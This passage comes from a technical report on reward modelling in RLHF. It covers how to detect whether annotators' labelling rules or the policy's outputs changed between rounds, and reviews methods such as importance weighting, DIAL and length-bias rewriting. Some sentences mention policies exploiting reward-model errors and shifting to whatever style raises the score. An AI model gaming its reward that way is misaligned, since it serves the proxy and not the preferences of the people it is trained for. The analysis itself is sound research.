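$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,\Delta S + \delta\,t\,\Delta S\big),$$

where $\Delta S$ is A's lead in style and $t$ is 0 for round 1 and 1 for round 2. The style coefficient is $\gamma$ in the first round and $\gamma + \delta$ in the second, so the test asks whether $\delta$ differs from zero.

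A clear result can have more than one explanation. In the normal model derived earlier, a change in the correlation between style and quality can change the style coefficient even if the labelling rule stays the same.

A feature's coefficient also depends on which other features the ranking model includes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 language models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It includes formatting, length and language features such as readability and vocabulary variety in one ranking model, and finds that many of their associations with votes overlap. A developer who adds readability to the ranking model in round 2 could therefore change the coefficient for length even if the data stayed the same, so the ranking models for both rounds should include the same features.

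The study also separates differences between models from differences between answers by the same model. This matters when each round draws on several policies, because the choice of which policies to compare could change a coefficient.

### Asking current annotators about old pairs

To test the labelling rule more directly, the developer can give current annotators a sample of pairs from round 1. The text is the same, so a new policy can't explain a systematic difference between their choices and the original labels. The old pairs should appear unmarked among new ones, in random order, so that annotators don't treat them differently.

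Annotators often contradict themselves, so the developer should check whether their choices have moved in one direction, such as towards the shorter response. If they have, giving half the annotators the old instructions would help show whether the instructions or the people caused the change.

This test can mislead when annotators write their own prompts, as Meta's did for Llama 2. The person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted, and another annotator who relabels the pair may judge it differently even if nobody's standards have changed. As a control, the developer can have other annotators relabel some current pairs too. If their choices differ from the prompt writers' in the same way for both rounds, the change of annotator is a more likely explanation than a change in standards.

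Old pairs also can't show how annotators react to a feature that appears in none of them. If policy 1 never used emoji, annotators could come to dislike emoji without changing any of their choices on round 1's pairs.

### Editing style at random

The most direct way to measure a style effect is to edit responses. In each round, the developer samples pairs and randomly shows one response in each pair with or without a list. If the edits preserve the content, the difference in win rate between the two versions is the average effect of the list.

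Language models can make the edits cheaply, but they also change other things. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) rewrote responses from HH-RLHF to reverse their sentiment, then rewrote them again to restore it. If the rewriter had changed nothing else, a reward model's scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they didn't.

Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with a second rewrite instead of with the original. Suppose a response contains a list and several typos. The language model turns the list into prose but also corrects the typos, so comparing this rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the list with the effect of the corrections. The model then turns the prose back into a list, which gives two rewrites that differ in the list and have no typos.

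Reber and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the reward must be additive. The first condition may fail for lists, because turning prose into a list tends to remove linking words, while turning a list into prose tends to add them. Reber and colleagues developed the method for reward models, but annotators could compare the same rewrites.

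Research has found that the effect of an attribute can differ substantially between responses that already have it and responses that lack it. This complicates comparisons across rounds. If policy 1 rarely writes lists and policy 2 nearly always does, editing mostly means adding lists in round 1 and removing them in round 2. The developer should report the two effects separately.

*JudgmentBench* comes close to combining edits with relabelling. Annotators returned to pairs they had judged before, but now saw the excellent output beside a longer version of the weaker one. If this reversed the difference in length and changed nothing else, averaging the win rates before and after would cancel the effect of length. For example, win rates of 70% and 60% would imply a rate of 65% at equal length, and an effect of 5 points in either direction from length. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that this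 calculation doesn't separate length bias from real quality, since a model asked to write more may also add content. Repeating some pairs unchanged would show whether the annotators' standards had shifted between sessions.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the longer response won 50% of pairs in one group of comparisons and the developer wants to detect a change of 5 points in another. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons needed in each group is

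$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 7.85}{0.05^2} = 1{,}570.$$

Here $p$ is the approximate value of the shares being compared, and $d$ is the difference to detect. 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the chosen significance and power. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 comparisons per group, and a 2-point difference about 9,800.

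Relabelling old pairs takes fewer pairs than comparing separate sets, because each pair acts as its own control. If annotators repeat 68% of their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about 1,000 relabelled pairs are enough to detect a 5-point shift.

Testing with random edits requires more comparisons. Measuring a style's effect in one round takes two groups, one with the style and one without it. Measuring how that effect changed between two rounds takes four groups, and the uncertainty of all four adds up. Detecting a 5-point change in the effect requires about 3,140 comparisons per group, or nearly 12,600 in total, which is more than twice the size of Llama 2's first weekly batch.

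A smaller design shows annotators both versions of the same response and records how often they choose the one with the list. It needs only 1,570 comparisons per round, but it measures the effect only when the content is equal. Annotators may also notice that the texts match and pay more attention to formatting than they normally would.

These figures assume independent comparisons. If each annotator contributes 50 comparisons to a single group and any two of those comparisons have a correlation of 0.02, the required number nearly doubles. The length study in *JudgmentBench* collected 300 judgements from 12 people, so the margin of error on a share near 50% would be 5.7 points even if every judgement were independent.

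A test that detects no change also doesn't prove that nothing changed. With 1,570 comparisons in each group and identical observed shares, the data would still be consistent with a true difference of up to 3.5 points in either direction.

### Combining the results

The shared label model, the relabelled pairs and the random edits have different blind spots, so their results are more informative together:

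| What changed between rounds | Style coefficient | Choices on old pairs | Style effect from edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift: style–quality correlation | Changes | Same | About the same |
| Input shift: mix of pairs, such as more near-ties | Usually changes | Same | Average changes; same within each kind of pair |
| Labelling rule: reaction to style | Usually changes | Change if the pairs differ in style | Changes within each kind of pair |
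| Labelling rule: standard for content | May change | Change if the pairs differ in that content | Same at equal content; average may change |

When the correlation in the normal model falls from 0.5 to −0.3, the style coefficient changes sign, but annotators would still make the same choices on old pairs. Adding one unit of style to a random response would raise its chance of winning by 5.3 percentage points in the first round and 5.7 in the second, a difference too small to detect in any affordable experiment.

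Two changes in the same round can offset each other in the style coefficient, so the tests with relabelled pairs and edits are worth running even when the coefficient looks stable.

### Why fitted graphs differ between rounds

A developer might run a causal discovery algorithm on each round and compare the graphs, rather than test one coefficient. Many of these algorithms start with a line between every two variables and remove it if the two are independent, either unconditionally or with some of the other variables held fixed. The graphs can differ between rounds even if the labelling rule never changes.

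The graphs from two rounds can differ by chance even when the real links are the same. If a test has an 80% probability of finding a real link, it will find that link in only one of two rounds 32% of the time. With ten such links and independent tests, the two graphs would differ somewhere 98% of the time. Such misses are more common when the responses vary less in style.

Opposing influences can also cancel, as they do in the normal model at a correlation of −0.2. The algorithm would then find style and label independent and remove the line between them, even though annotators like style a little. Recording quality perfectly would not prevent this, because the algorithm removes the line if the two are independent with no other variable held fixed. The algorithms rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that influences never cancel exactly. In practice, near-cancellation causes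 the same problem, because at a correlation of −0.15 the developer would need almost 10,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the link.

Pooling the rounds can add a false link to the graph. Suppose 20% of prompts are hard and 30% of responses have lists in round 1, and these shares rise to 60% and 90% in round 2. Suppose also that within each round, lists are equally common on hard and easy prompts. If the pooled data has equal numbers from each round, lists appear in 75% of responses to hard prompts and 50% of responses to easy ones. A causal discovery algorithm would then connect difficulty and lists only because both rose between rounds.

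Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, show how ignoring changes produces such false links. They also warn against fitting a graph to each dataset and comparing the results, because small samples miss real links and a large number of tests produces false alarms. Their solution is to pool the data and add the dataset's number, here the round, as a variable. The algorithm then works in two stages:

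1. It tests whether each variable is independent of the round once other variables are held fixed. If the labels are independent of the round given the prompt and responses, the data provide no evidence that the labelling rule changed.
2. It tests the links between the remaining variables, holding the round fixed where necessary. This removes the false link between difficulty and lists.

If a variable stays linked to the round, its mechanism seems to have changed, and a selection diagram would need an extra arrow pointing to it. Changes between rounds can also help establish an arrow's direction, though the order of events already settles that for text and labels. Huang and colleagues use a test that can detect nonlinear relations, because a test for correlation alone could miss a change.

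The method depends on assumptions that preference data often violate. Any hidden common cause must stay constant within a round, but response quality varies from pair to pair, and the developer may not have measured it. If quality is unmeasured, labels can depend on the round even when the labeling rule is fixed, an ambiguity that also affects the shared label model. Huang and colleagues also assume random samples, but Meta selected pairs partly by their differences in length and emoji.

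### When errors carry over to the next round

Standard errors for a single round usually treat the policy that produced its responses as given. But chance errors in round 1's labels affect the reward model, the next policy and so the next batch. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive how much uncertainty this adds when each model trains on data that the previous model helped to produce. With one parameter, their result reduces to

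$$V_{t+1} = g^2 V_t + \Sigma.$$

$V_t$ is the variance of the estimate after $t$ updates, scaled by the sample size. $\Sigma$ is the part due to the current sample, and $g$ is how far the next estimate moves when the current one moves by one unit. An analysis that treats each round separately leaves out $g^2 V_t$. If $g$ and $\Sigma$ stay constant and $g$ lies between −1 and 1, the true variance settles at $\Sigma/(1-g^2)$.

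The test used a simulated lending market, where higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. Each model therefore changes who applies for the next loans, but the chance that a given borrower defaults stays the same, so the example is a pure input shift. With strong feedback, $g$ was about 0.57. The formula then implies that the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.22 and that a nominal 95% interval should contain the true value about 89% of the time. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the interval after 20 rounds contained the true value 88.8% of the time. Including the inherited uncertainty raised this to 94.7%.

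In an experiment closer to best-of-K selection, a small router chose between a fast and a slow mode of a language model for each of five responses, then trained on which mode had produced the best one. Feedback was weak, with $g$ around 0.07, and both kinds of interval contained the true value about 94.7% of the time. Nobody appears to have measured $g$ for RLHF with human annotators.

For the shared label model, both the sign and the size of $g$ matter. If the estimates from two rounds each have sampling variance $\Sigma$, the variance of the change between them is $(1-g)^2\Sigma + \Sigma$, compared with $2\Sigma$ for independent rounds. In the earlier example where a reward model overshoots on length, $g$ is −0.75 with the stronger KL penalty, so the standard error of the change is 43% larger than it would be for independent rounds. With a positive $g$ below 1, it would be smaller than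 for independent rounds.

This correction applies to claims about what would happen if the developer repeated the whole project. The ordinary standard error still describes how precisely the developer has measured the responses of the policy it actually trained. Tests that relabel old pairs or edit current responses concern particular texts, so they don't need the correction.

Gao and colleagues estimate the strength of feedback by slightly altering the deployed model and collecting data from each altered version. Their theory requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and a fresh batch for every update, so it doesn't directly cover large neural reward models or pooled data. A developer could still apply the idea to one feature by slightly raising the reward for lists, training a second policy, and measuring how much the style coefficient changes in the next round.

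## Which methods help a reward model carry over to the next round?

If the tests point to an input shift, the old labels are still correct, but they cover pairs that the new policy rarely produces. Developers can try several methods to get more out of those labels before paying for new ones.

### Giving old comparisons new weights

Importance weighting makes one policy's comparisons stand in for another's. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce a certain pair, that pair counts three times in training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the weight of a comparison is

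$$w = \frac{\pi_t(a_c \mid x)\,\pi_t(a_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(a_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(a_r \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi_t$ is the current one. This is the ratio between the full distributions of comparisons in the two rounds. The prompts and the labelling rule appear in both distributions and cancel, so the method assumes that neither has changed. The developer also needs each response's probability under the policy that wrote it. That is easy to compute if the developer kept the old policy, but difficult for human-written text or for responses that a model rewrote, as in some of CharacterFlywheel's pairs.

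The weights are useful when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. In the earlier length example, annotators like 240 words best, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Policy 1's comparisons mostly favour longer responses, but in some pairs both responses exceed 240 words, and annotators tend to prefer the shorter one. Policy 2 averages 260 words, so weighting gives those pairs more influence, and the retrained reward model learns to prefer shorter responses without any new labels. A reward model that could represent the best length, and had enough data to learn it, would not need the weights.

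The full procedure alternates between the two models:

1. The developer samples pairs from the supervised model, collects labels and trains a reward model.
2. PPO trains the policy against this reward model on 100,000 generated responses.
3. The developer computes weights for the current policy and retrains the reward model on the same labelled pairs.
4. PPO continues with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the current policy instead of the supervised model, and PPO's optimiser and its estimate of expected reward start afresh.

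Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat.

### How much data survives the weighting?

After weighting, a few comparisons can dominate the training. Suppose one feature $z$ of the responses is normally distributed with variance 1, and the new policy raises its mean from 0 to $\delta$. The weight of a single response is then

$$w = e^{\delta z - \delta^2/2},$$

which has mean 1 and mean square $e^{\delta^2}$. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision. As a share of the data, it is

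$$\frac{(E[w])^2}{E[w^2]} = e^{-\delta^2}$$

for one response, and $e^{-2\delta^2}$ for a pair of independent responses.

| Shift $\delta$ | KL divergence per response | Effective share, one response | Effective share, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 nats | 78% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 2 nats | 2% | 0.03% |

At $\delta = 2$, a dataset of 1.4 million comparisons, the size of Llama 2's, would be equivalent to about 470 comparisons. Real policies often move much further. At the roughly 25 nats inferred for Bai and colleagues' policies, the share for a pair under the normal model is $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero.

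Best-of-K selection shifts the response distribution less, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most K. If a policy exactly reproduces the best of ten, the effective share of the old data is 19% for single responses and 3.6% for pairs. These losses still accumulate over several rounds of selection.

The experiments with language models therefore used heavily flattened weights. If $p_1$ and $p_t$ are a pair's probabilities under the old and current policies, its weight was

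$$\left(\frac{p_t}{0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_t}\right)^{0.001}.$$

No pair can have a weight above 1.003, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write than the old policy was still has a weight of 0.986. Flattening the weights keeps nearly all the data but gives up most of the correction. In the normal model, raising the original weights to a power $\eta$ makes the old data resemble data from a policy whose mean has moved by $\eta\delta$ instead of $\delta$, which is a thousandth of the full shift when $\eta = 0.001$.

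### What produced the improvement?

The policies still improved. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the pairs, then judged how often each trained policy beat the reference responses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chat requests:

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | One reward-model retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
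| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three repetitions, and the others come from single runs. The gains on chat are small. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a weak DPO baseline of 64.8%. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a timed run, the whole procedure took 653 minutes instead of 549, which is little extra time compared with collecting new labels.

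Much of this improvement seems to come from the change in the KL penalty. In a single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the full method's gain. Simply weakening the penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

It isn't clear that the weights caused the rest. The ablation doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, and the weights were already nearly equal. A newly trained reward model might help simply because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit its errors. Win rates also didn't consistently improve with less flattening. They were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% as $\eta$ rose from 0.001 to 0.03, again in single runs.

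The length example shows why the two changes can work well together. Assume that there is enough data for exact weights, and that each update moves the average length by 1.5 times the distance between 240 words and the average on which the reward model was fitted:

| What the developer updates | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 200 | 260 | 170 | 305 | 102.5 |
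| KL reference only | 200 | 260 | 320 | 380 | 440 |
| Both | 200 | 260 | 230 | 245 | 237.5 |

With both changes, each update starts from responses that the reward model scores accurately, and the average length settles at 240 words. In the real experiment, moving the reference alone worked well, perhaps because the original reward model was still useful somewhat beyond its training data.

### Matching the new policy's unlabelled responses

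Importance weighting can't account for responses that are missing from the old data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) instead trains the reward model on the old comparisons together with unlabelled responses from the new policy. The method, DIAL, tries to make the two sets of responses similar in the representation the model uses to assign scores.

A language model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A reward head converts the embedding into a score and learns from the old labels in the usual way. A second head, the critic, learns to give old responses higher values than new ones. The language model then adjusts its embeddings to shrink the gap that the critic found. In simplified form, the objective is

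$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\; L_{\text{old}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\big(E_{\text{old}}[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,a)] - E_{\text{new}}[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,a)]\big),$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the old comparisons, $d$ is the critic's output and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the matching. The parameters $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ belong to the language model, the reward head and the critic. A further penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change. With that limit, the largest gap the critic can find is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.

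Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a policy that drifted during training. They trained the 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 20 passes over 227 prompts, which mixed questions that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, with questions a model should refuse. After each pass, the policy wrote one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those responses. A larger language model checked whether the policy complied or refused as it should.

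Over three repetitions, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster than one trained against a fixed reward model, and it did better on held-out questions. Wu and Choudhury show these results only as curves. They also used a falling learning rate in the DIAL runs, although they report that the same schedule didn't help the baseline. Every prompt in the test had a clear right answer, so the results give little evidence of how DIAL handles a gradual change in style.

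The other experiments with DIAL give a better idea of the size of the benefit. When a reward model was trained on English preferences and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. When the model was trained on formal rewrites of Reddit posts and tested on the originals, DIAL raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. In both cases the content stayed roughly the same while its form changed, which suits DIAL best.

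A new policy usually changes the content as well. Suppose half of policy 1's responses are good, the reward model separates them perfectly from the bad ones, and 80% of policy 2's responses are good. If the two sets of embeddings match exactly, half of policy 2's responses have embeddings like those of policy 1's bad responses. Only 20% of policy 2's responses are bad, so at least 30% are good but receive the scores of bad ones. The reward model could still rank policy 2's responses correctly against each other if the best ones scored highest, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

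Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the texts themselves. Training can't change that distance, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between embeddings. They acknowledge that embeddings can match in the wrong way. In a toy task, a model learns to pick the vegetable from a list of fruit, then has to pick the fruit from a list of vegetables. The model could match fruit with vegetables and still apply the rule "not fruit".

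Matching also removes information about new features from the reward head's input. If policy 2 starts to use emoji, well-matched embeddings contain little trace of them, so the reward model neither rewards nor penalises emoji. This helps if annotators don't care about emoji, but the developer can't know whether they do without labels.

### Making style uninformative

A developer who already suspects a particular feature can change the training pairs so that the feature no longer predicts the label. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) does this for length by using a language model to rewrite responses.

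They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer and made some rewrites that changed the length but kept the meaning, for instance by removing filler, and others that changed the content but kept the length, for instance by replacing a specific detail. They used a classifier to check whether the meaning was unchanged and five length bands to check the length.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. Kim and colleagues compare B with versions of A shortened to B's length, and A with versions of B lengthened to A's length. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, as it did for 47% of the pairs, they treat the original preference as length bias. They then train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer original responses to equally long versions with worse content, which gives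 about 412,000 training pairs in total.

This assumes that rewriting can change a response's length without changing its content, and that any preference between equally long responses reflects quality. The second assumption is doubtful here because a reward model, not a person, supplies the reversed preferences. A reversal can mean that length affected the model's scores, but random errors in the scores can also cause one. It doesn't show that annotators would choose B over a shortened A, since they may have picked A for its content.

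On comparisons where people preferred a clearly shorter response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The original model was strongly biased towards length, and the new one is close to guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to chance, and accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The training seems to have removed useful information along with the bias.

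The policy trained against the new reward model nevertheless did better. In an automated comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for the policy trained against the original reward model. Its responses were also little more than half as long. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to more concise, better responses, but the reward model's benchmark scores don't explain how training against it produced them.

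CharacterFlywheel uses a simpler approach, a filter on differences in length and emoji count. The paper's main text doesn't compare results with and without the filter, but the normal model gives an idea of what such a filter does.

Suppose the style–quality correlation is 0.5 and the filter keeps only pairs whose difference in style is below half a standard deviation, which is 38% of them. The more stylish response wins 55% of the remaining pairs, compared with 65% before filtering, so a reward model gains less by relying on style. But the filter doesn't change how often the more stylish response wins at any given difference in style, so the style coefficient is still 0.53. The remaining pairs contain only about 3% of the original information about that coefficient. The reward model therefore learns very little about style, rather than learning that style is irrelevant, and it has to extrapolate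 if a later policy's responses differ widely in length.

Both methods also require the developer to name the feature in advance, and any fixed list goes out of date. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so a policy that can no longer gain from length may start using bold type or a warm tone instead. Policies also develop habits that nobody would have thought to list. Meta's model overused phrases such as "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Nie and colleagues therefore kept adding features to the set they monitored. They also built a tool that removed repetitive phrases from the fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

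Rewritten pairs are easier to update than human labels, because the developer can rewrite the new policy's responses without asking annotators. RRM's mixed pairs share this advantage and don't require the developer to specify features. But with all these methods, the developer decides that style shouldn't count. If annotators really find lists easier to read, a reward model that ignores lists represents their preferences less accurately.

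### Keeping only relations that hold in every round

A developer can look for relations that stay the same while the policy changes, rather than deciding in advance which features are spurious. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It needs data from several environments, which here would be the rounds.

The procedure tests every possible set of features to see whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in all environments. It then reports only the features that belong to every set that passes. The set of true direct causes should pass, so a feature outside it can be reported only if the test wrongly rejects that set. With tests at the 5% level, the probability that all the reported features are direct causes is at least 95%.

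In the normal model, annotators choose by $\Phi(\Delta Q + 0.2\,\Delta S)$ in both rounds, while the style–quality correlation falls from 0.5 to −0.3. If the developer has measured quality exactly, the coefficients are:

| Features in the model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Same in both rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.53 | −0.07 | No |
| Quality | 1.08 | 0.92 | No |
| Quality and style | 1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.2 | Yes |

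With enough data, only the last set passes, so the procedure correctly reports both features. If annotators ignored style, quality alone would also pass, and the procedure would drop style. The procedure therefore finds the features that influence the label, whether or not the developer wants them to.

The procedure needs an adjustment for comparisons when the interface shows the two responses in random order. The first response then wins half the time in every round. The empty set of features passes if the outcome is equally common in every environment, so here it always passes. The procedure reports only features that appear in every passing set, so it would never report any. A developer can exclude the empty set, but only if it is certain that at least one measured feature influences the labels.

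The guarantee also requires that the outcome respond to its causes in the same way in every environment, though the environments may differ in any other way, and that no unmeasured factor influence both the features and the outcome. Preference data can easily violate both conditions.

If the labelling rule changes, the set of true causes no longer passes. Usually no other set passes either, which warns the developer, but sometimes the changes cancel and a wrong set passes. For example, if the style effect rises from 0.2 to 0.43 while the correlation between style and quality falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the coefficient on style alone is 0.53 in both rounds. With enough data, style would be the only set to pass, and the procedure would report it as the sole cause of the labels.

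An analyst who doesn't measure quality can draw the wrong conclusion even when annotators apply the same rule in both rounds. Suppose annotators ignore style, but style and quality have a correlation of 0.5 in both rounds. Without a measure of quality, the analyst finds a style coefficient of 0.38 each time and concludes that style influences the labels. Length and completeness could behave like this, since complete answers tend to be long whichever policy writes them. Noisy quality grades can instead make the correct pair of features fail the test. In the earlier example, they produce a style coefficient of 0.41 in one round and 0.04 in the other.

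Invariant causal prediction also needs rounds that differ enough. If the policy has barely changed, almost every set of features passes the test, and few features belong to all the passing sets. Meta's dated batches could serve as environments, but the filter had already removed much of the variation in length and emoji. The Llama 2, HH-RLHF and CharacterFlywheel papers don't report trying the method on their batches.

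### Which shift does each method address?

| Method | Input shift | Changed labelling rule | What still needs new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Helps if the old data contain enough pairs like the new ones | No help | Responses the old policy almost never wrote |
| DIAL | Can help if the form changes more than the content | No help | Checking that good responses match good ones |
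| Rewritten pairs | Help with the features the developer names | Help only if the developer wants the feature ignored anyway | Learning whether annotators value the feature |
| Filtering pairs | Reduces reliance on the named features | No help | Learning how annotators react to large differences |
| Invariant causal prediction | Can find stable causes if quality is measured well | May give a warning, or a wrong answer | Grades for quality, and each new round's comparisons |

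For an input shift, pooling all rounds is a sensible starting point, given its results in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. The other methods can be added to it. Weighting is most promising after a small policy update, when the effective sample is still large. After a large update, the developer has to flatten the weights so much that they hardly correct anything. Gauthier and colleagues' steering correction applies to policy training instead, and it also relies on new comparisons to keep the reward model up to date.

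When the labelling rule changes, the reward model needs new labels from people who follow the current rule. If relabelling old pairs shows that only the labellers' reaction to one feature has changed, a few thousand comparisons labelled under the current rule may be enough to estimate a correction for that feature and keep the rest of the reward model.

The developer also needs new labels when the policy starts doing something that no annotator has seen, no matter how the old comparisons are weighted, matched or rewritten. A few hundred comparisons between responses chosen to differ in the new behavior would be enough to reveal any strong reaction to it.
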